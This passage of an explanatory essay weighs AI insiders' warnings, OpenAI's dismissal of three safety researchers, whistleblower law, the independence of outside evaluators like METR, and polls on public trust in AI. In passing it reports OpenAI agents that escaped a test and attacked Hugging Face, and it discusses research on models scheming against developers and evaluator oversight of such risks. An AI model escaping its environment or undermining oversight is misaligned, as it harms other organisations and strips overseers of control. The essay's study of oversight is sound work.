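Newport's proposal is more practical than anything in Coxon's post. It also exposes a gap in the insiders' reasoning, since "a rival will build it if we don't" doesn't explain why a company needs to build this particular thing. But Newport has to guess what Hubinger meant, and he may have guessed wrong. Coxon wrote about superhuman systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire power and resources, which covers much more than hacking agents. Newport also gives no revenue figures. Although he is a fierce critic of the companies, he has to rely on OpenAI's own scan of tens of millions of interactions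 with ordinary coding agents, which found no high-severity incidents, to show that those agents are safe.

### What giving up money proves

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". People rarely give up money to say things they don't believe, so his giving up the shares is evidence that his warning is sincere.

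Some made-up numbers illustrate how strong this evidence might be. Suppose a departing employee is, as far as we know, equally likely to believe the warning or to be pretending, and that 10% of believers but only 1% of pretenders would give up their shares to deliver it. Out of 1,000 believers and 1,000 pretenders, 100 believers and 10 pretenders would do so. The chance that someone who gives up their shares is sincere is therefore 100 in 110, or about 91%. If employees could give the warning and keep their shares, perhaps 40% of believers and 20% of pretenders would give it, and the chance of sincerity would be only 400 in 600, or about 67%.

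But Coxon could be sincere and wrong. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a company is taking unacceptable risks. Suppose also that if it were, 60% of employees like Coxon would come to believe it was, and that if it weren't, 30% would still believe it was, because the people who apply for these jobs are the ones who expect AI to be extremely powerful. Learning that such an employee sincerely believes it should then raise our estimate only modestly, from 20% to 33%.

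A document could change our minds much more. Suppose an employee produces a message in which a manager orders staff to skip a safety test, and suppose such a message would surface at 15% of reckless companies but only 0.5% of careful ones. The probability that the company is reckless would then rise from the same 20% to 88%, which is why the complaint about vagueness matters so much. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he isn't lying, but much weaker evidence that he is right.

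Coxon also still has equity in OpenAI, so his financial ties are less simple than the lost shares suggest. If alarm about AI frightens investors, his warning could cost him even more money, which makes it more credible. If alarm works as advertising, as some critics believe, he could still profit from it. He also gained a huge audience within a day and began a media tour, which some people would enjoy more than a job in pretraining. None of this is a reason to think him insincere, but losing a share grant doesn't rule out every other motive.

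Hubinger and Marks gave up less, since they kept their jobs. But their comments could have annoyed their employer shortly before its share sale, and neither seemed to have much need to comment.

### More than a thousand signatures

*Pacing the Frontier* appears to offer more than a thousand witnesses, compared with one for a single resignation, but people who work together, read the same essays and hear about the same incidents tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors weaken the combined evidence of a group.

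Imagine that each signer makes an estimate of the danger, and that each estimate is wrong by some amount. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far off it is likely to be) is the variance of one person's estimate divided by *n*, the number of people. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The group is then only as informative as this many independent people:

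*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 1,100 signers and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,100 / 110.9, or about 10. Nobody has measured the real correlation among AI company employees, so the following figures are only illustrations:

| Correlation between errors | 100 signers are worth | 1,100 signers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

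If the signers' views have a correlation of 0.1, the first hundred signatures provide about as much evidence as nine independent people, and the next thousand add less than one more person would. However many people sign, the letter can't provide more evidence than ten people who reached their views separately, perhaps in different countries and professions.

The formula is a rough guide, because signing a letter is not the same as making an estimate. It also applies only to shared errors, whereas people can agree because they have all seen the same accurate information. If a thousand employees are worried because they read the internal logs of the Hugging Face attack, they might be right to worry. But outsiders would learn more from one careful description of the logs than from another thousand signatures.

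The number of signatures is better evidence about the employees themselves. It shows that many of them support slowing down, which would be hard to learn from a few resignations. Signing in large numbers also gives the signers some protection, because a company can fire three researchers much more easily than several hundred.

### Who joins and who speaks

Insiders share errors partly because people don't join AI companies at random. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and promised a safer approach, so it probably attracted people who were worried about AI before they had seen any secrets. This may also explain Marks's remark about senior employees. They may be more concerned because they see more, or because those who joined early, and have since been promoted, were the most concerned to begin with.

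Departures also give a skewed picture, because someone who leaves horrified may write a post that 100 million people read, while someone who leaves reassured or bored usually just starts another job. Fear of losing a job, shares or friends skews the picture the other way by keeping worried people quiet. It is hard to say which effect is larger. An anonymous survey of every employee at a company would help, especially if it asked about events, such as whether they had personally seen someone skip a required test, rather than feelings.

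### The OpenAI dismissals

AI companies tolerate a surprising amount of criticism from their researchers. Curi describes largely permissive policies on what they may post on X, and OpenAI's president cancelled his political donation after some of these researchers openly criticised the group due to receive it. On 11 September Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that it let him say so.

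About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him, along with Wang and another researcher, Mikita Balesni. On 10 September, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had called it dangerous to speed towards AI that improves itself. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it.

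OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

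*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the researchers' response on 8 October, which consisted of a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

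OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep models easy to monitor, keep working with outside evaluators and preserve an open culture.

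Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether OpenAI retaliated. Wang's account gives the company some support, because it shows that the handling of information was an issue in at least one case. The timing and the lack of anything in writing support the researchers. OpenAI could probably settle much of the argument by saying what each researcher shared and which rule that broke, but it has given no specifics publicly. METR declined to comment.

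OpenAI may well let its employees voice any opinion they like and have fired these three over their handling of information. That would still make it hard for outsiders to learn from insiders. An employee could safely announce a 10% chance of extinction, which nobody can check, but would risk their job by giving an evaluator verifiable details of an incident. Such rules may therefore explain some of the vagueness that Forlini complains about.

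The researchers also said that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

Other disputes are just as hard to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that cases like this discourage others because almost nobody can prove retaliation. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI is trying to prove it in court. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he claims that the company dismissed him after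 he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. If the case goes ahead, both sides may have to produce documents, and outsiders would learn more from those than from an exchange of posts on X.

### What the law protects

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, explain that American law has no single rule for them. A federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover private companies. Private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only people who report that someone has broken the law. If an OpenAI employee had warned officials before July that the company's agents might escape from a test and attack another company, it would have been unclear whether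 the law protected that employee.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further by protecting some warnings about safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects them only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The extinction that Coxon fears would meet this threshold, but Hitzig's concern about advertising would not, and an employee who found a flaw in a test environment might struggle to show that it could cause $1 billion in damage. The law therefore seems to suit the largest and least checkable warnings better than the modest, specific ones that would be most useful as evidence.

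The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to employees of AI companies. They would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and could report it inside or outside the company. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force later disputes into arbitration, which is usually private and so keeps the facts from the public.

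In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. This version covers contractors too. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August, and any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

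These proposals might not have helped the people in the best-known cases. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports to a manager, a regulator or a legislator. METR is a private nonprofit, so these laws are unlikely to protect an employee who gave it confidential details without permission. They would probably not cover a resignation post on X either, particularly one that reported no specific danger to anyone in authority.

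## How independent are outside evaluators and safety organisations?

OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired was partly about what they had told outside safety organisations. The best known of these organisations is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and investigates accidents involving them. Journalists and legislators turn to METR and similar bodies for judgements that don't come from a company. How reliable those judgements are depends on each organisation's funding, access and personal ties.

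### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives its share of one award as about $17 million. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report about another $71 million in commitments over six months.

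METR has also become stricter about whose gifts it accepts. In an earlier forum post, its founder Beth Barnes was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made by, or at the direction of, a frontier company's employee.

METR does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. In a hostile but detailed essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hard to distinguish from cash. They aren't quite the same, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but losing them would leave METR with less money for research.

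The donors' own interests are harder to trace. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is probably the most important donor in AI safety. The announcement doesn't show what stake any of them has in Anthropic now.

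METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but Gyges traces an indirect connection. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, a large American research organisation, and that programme provided $10 million of METR's recent funding. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in recent commitments, it makes up about 14% of them.

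Donors who own shares in Anthropic could gain from a lenient evaluation of the company. But they also fund safety work because they are worried about AI, so they might equally want METR to be strict. Their shares create a conflict of interest, but we can't tell from the shares alone whether they would prefer a lenient or a strict evaluation.

A less obvious problem is that a few donors fund many of the organisations people quote. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Epoch AI is a research group whose estimates of computing power and AI progress often appear in the news. Its *Funders* page lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including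 $22.7 million in October 2026. A Transformer article that quoted Epoch AI's figures alongside a METR finding would seem to draw on three independent organisations, but Coefficient Giving's money has reached all three.

Conflicts like these will probably become more common as Anthropic's staff get richer. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had promised shares worth billions of dollars. Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei counts among the company's costly acts in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People who give away their shares no longer profit from them, but a foundation that keeps the shares has more to spend when Anthropic does well. METR's ban stops direct gifts from employees, but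 METR accepts money from pooled funds, so an employee's gift to such a fund may still reach it.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI brought in as assessors in November. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell to them.

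Medical research gives good reason to worry about sponsors' influence, but nobody has measured a funding effect among AI evaluators. For METR, at least, AI companies' control of information is probably a bigger problem than their money.

### What METR can publish about Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. It also wants evaluators not to own shares in the companies they assess. Anthropic is working with two other organisations, SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

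METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. But the company can require the team to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

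Anthropic's aim of withholding information that could speed up AI development is reasonable, and people who want development to slow down should share it. But outsiders need much of the same information to check METR's conclusions, and they can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it had to. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

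The arrangement still revealed something that outsiders could not have found out themselves. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

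The public statement was therefore true but a little misleading, and only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

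Redactions aren't always this extensive. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

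METR researcher Ajeya Cotra sees a danger in relying on evaluators' private judgement. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too undeveloped for evaluators to "verify" or "audit" much. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, publishing it is much better than relying on a trusted expert's verdict.

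### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced its programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can see some internal models, training records and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will choose its own priorities within that run.

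This is less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he thinks the company is retreating from Altman's promise.

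These are the published terms for three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's original commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive details | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
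| Other limits | – | Conditions on using what employees say | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. The rule about internal models could be a serious restriction, because some of the most worrying behaviour happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face attack, which happened much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's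 board, which will receive its full findings, but it could not tell the public.

The conditions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also quite strict. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

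Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for three days. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that unapproved employees can't quietly tip Apollo off, and they may well remember what happened to the colleagues who talked to METR.

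Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. This right is valuable because it stops a company from claiming that an evaluator approved something it never saw, but it doesn't give the evaluator any more information.

Neither company has to let the evaluators stay. Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove METR, and OpenAI's pilots end on their own. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, but the details aren't final, and OpenAI had to approve each of the staff Transluce sent. An evaluator that wants to return has some reason to avoid displeasing the company. Ending access after a critical report would hurt a company because people would notice, but quietly offering less access next time would hurt it much less.

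### Friends, former colleagues and a closed culture

People who evaluate AI companies and people who work at them often know each other well. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and that it also hired people from effective altruist funding and recruiting organisations. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at the companies.

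METR has disclosed some of its ties to AI companies. Gyges quotes it as acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky in some of its early work. Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

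Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff can affect evaluators' judgement even if nobody does any favours. An evaluator who eats lunch with Anthropic's researchers is likely to learn why each decision seemed sensible at the time, and may find it harder to describe the result as reckless. The evaluator may also learn where to look for problems. Independence rules borrowed from accounting would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, at least until more of them work at universities or for governments.

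Transformer is more concerned about a shared way of thinking. Safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, partly because universities and journals are too slow. They often publish on LessWrong, a discussion site. The related AI Alignment Forum admits new members only once existing members trust them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

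Such a group can easily share mistakes. Transformer cites a paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. The paper compares this research to studies of ape language fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. A researcher who already expects AI to rebel might make the same mistake with an odd test result. Transformer's main funder belongs to the community the article criticises, so the article probably wasn't written to please that funder.

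The Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative advocacy group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, describes AI safety as a deliberate, self-reinforcing system in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). In its account, companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. The group worries that people who used to police speech on social media will now decide what AI models may say.

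The group is partly right about the funding. Investors in AI companies do support organisations that assess those companies, and some of the same donors pay for journalism. But the companies don't pay METR for its assessments, so these aren't commissioned in the usual sense. The group also objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether METR can test a model. METR also keeps agreeing with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe is low, which would be odd if it profited from fear.

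The Foundation for Freedom Online thinks evaluators exaggerate the danger, while Gyges thinks they are too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Both could be right if METR's staff were too worried about AI in general but too trusting of the company they knew best. Readers can check at least the second accusation against METR's published reviews.

### Does a critical review show independence?

On 20 October METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's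 safeguards and training. They weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

An organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic would probably not have written this. However, METR wrote the review under its older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. So the review shows that Anthropic tolerated some harsh criticism, which is to its credit. It is weaker evidence that METR could have published something Anthropic really wanted to stop, and a reader can't know whether the possibility of a veto affected the first draft.

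METR has also criticised the company more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey in Anthropic's report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

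In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or evidence but agreed that the risk was low. One explanation is that the risk was low. Current models have obvious limits, and someone with no connection to Anthropic could easily reach the same view. Another is that METR criticises freely but stops short of criticism that would seriously harm the company. Saying that a report is poorly argued does a company much less harm than saying that its model is too dangerous to use.

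We can't tell from these reviews which explanation is correct, but we might be able to from later ones. METR's agreement in October depended mostly on the models' limited abilities, and that reason will get weaker as the models improve. If Anthropic's safeguards don't improve as quickly, METR should eventually disagree with the conclusion as well as the argument. It would also help if evaluators without METR's friendships examined the same private evidence and published their own verdict.

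### Pressure on critics

Companies can also make it harder to criticise them. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofit groups. One went to Encode, a small group that had worked on California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena. He said it demanded his private messages about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

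Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk had funded it. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, since a group that intervenes in a lawsuit can expect questions about its ties to either side. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led work on the company's mission, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great".

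A company's subpoena can discourage critics even if the company has a good legal reason for it. OpenAI can easily afford the lawyers, but a group with a handful of employees may have to stop other work to respond. Other small groups might then decide not to criticise OpenAI, and nobody could measure how much criticism was lost.

In October 2026, Anthropic responded to the same critic with an argument rather than a court document. Calvin had published a list of complaints about the company, including its huge deals for computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied at length, in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He defended most of the company's record, conceded some mistakes and said he thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism "basically every day". However, it is easier for a company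 to respond graciously when nobody is suing it.

Pressure on evaluators is harder to see than pressure on campaigners. METR needs AI companies' permission to do much of its work, so it has more to lose from a public quarrel than Calvin, who didn't need Anthropic's permission to make his complaints. METR declined to comment when OpenAI fired the researcher who had been its technical contact, and the following month it became one of OpenAI's assessors. It may have had excellent reasons to keep quiet, such as its confidentiality obligations, but outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it was also partly protecting its access.

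### A checklist, applied to METR

Readers can ask the following questions of any organisation that offers an independent opinion about AI companies. The answers for METR show that independence is usually a matter of degree.

1. *Could a company cut its income?* Not by much. METR has many donors and takes no company money, though it would miss the free tokens.
2. *Would its donors lose money if the company did badly?* Some might. METR names many of its supporters but doesn't list what they own, so a reader would have to look for each donor's current investments.
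3. *Does it disclose its funding and its dealings with companies?* Partly. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality, from public to available only to a few staff, and the policy covers funding and relationships with companies as well as technical secrets.
4. *Can it see enough to check what the company says?* At Anthropic it can see a lot. At OpenAI its first alignment assessment covers a single training run. It also has few people for the job: Gyges gives its total staff as about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands.
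5. *Can the company change or block what it publishes?* Anthropic can no longer block METR's reports, but can remove so much evidence that readers have to take the conclusions on trust.
6. *Can the company end the arrangement?* Yes, because no law requires either company to keep METR.
7. *Are its staff close to the company's?* Yes. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. This lets readers allow for the friendships but doesn't remove them.
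8. *Has it told the company something unwelcome?* Yes, repeatedly, though in the three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described above it accepted that the risk was low.

METR does well on money and disclosure, less well on access, and badly on personal ties, so we have reason to trust some of its statements more than others. We can be fairly confident in its report that Anthropic miscounted a survey response, because Anthropic could easily disprove the claim if it were false. When METR judges that the overall risk is low based on evidence that Anthropic has redacted, we are relying on the judgment of a few people who know Anthropic's staff socially and need the company's permission for future access.

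## Whom does the public believe about AI risk?

Few people will read METR's reviews, so most have to decide whom to believe from much less information, often only the speaker's job title. Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans trust independent scientists on AI about twice as much as they trust the heads of AI companies. One widely quoted pair of figures makes this gap look twice as wide as it is.

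### Trust on one scale

Morning Consult polled 1,501 American adults online on 27–30 May 2026. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, and that 13% trusted AI company chief executives "a lot". Comparing these figures is misleading because the first combines two answers and the second includes only one. The press release doesn't give the combined figure for chief executives. It must be at least 13%, and it can't be above 54% because the release calls scientists the most trusted group. The network is a policy forum whose annual gala has Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia among its sponsors, though it is hard to see what they would gain from this omission.

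In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24% of Americans had "a lot of" (3%) or "some" (21%) trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

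The fairest comparison is roughly 54% to 24%, but the May poll asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders generally. The share of people who trust the companies' leaders "a lot" was also different, at 13% in May and 3% in September. Some of that fall could be real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two polls, but some of it probably comes from the polls' wording and method. Because the polls can differ by ten points on one answer, the 30-point gap is only approximate.

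Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. But the question covers every business that uses AI, including banks, shops and employers, most of which have never issued warnings about extinction.

| Whom people were judging | What the question was about | "A lot" | "A lot" or "some" | Poll |
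|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientists | Making decisions about AI | – | 54% | Washington AI Network, May |
| AI company chief executives | Making decisions about AI | 13% | Between 13% and 54% | Washington AI Network, May |
| Leaders of AI companies | Trust in general | 3% | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Businesses | Using AI responsibly | – | 27% | Gallup, 2026 |

Warning people about AI doesn't seem to have made executives more or less trusted. In August, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) described a CNBC poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35%. Respondents distrusted Sam Altman, who has often warned about AI, about as much as Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, has dismissed "speculative" risks (69% and 71%). The two men differ in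 many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust anyone else. In the May poll, 34% said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement more on AI regulation, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. The heaviest users of AI preferred the chief executive, by 44% to 34%. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. The institute campaigns on existential risk and this result suits its campaign, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

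These results are mostly American. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that distrust was concentrated almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries, while Africa, South America and Asia averaged a net trust score of about +50. Europe may be in between. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

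### AI scientists are less popular than other scientists

Polls about "independent scientists" may overstate how much the public trusts the scientists who study AI. In February 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked 1,716 American adults to rate AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5 (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025). AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general, but only 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56. Respondents also thought AI scientists were less likely to share their values (2.67 against 3.19). AI scientists scored lowest, 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences.

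So people doubt AI scientists' caution and motives more than their ability. The ratings don't separate university researchers from company employees, so they don't show which group people had in mind. Someone who hears "AI scientist" may well picture a person at OpenAI. If that explains the low scores, a university researcher who appears on television only as an "AI expert" could suffer from the companies' reputation.

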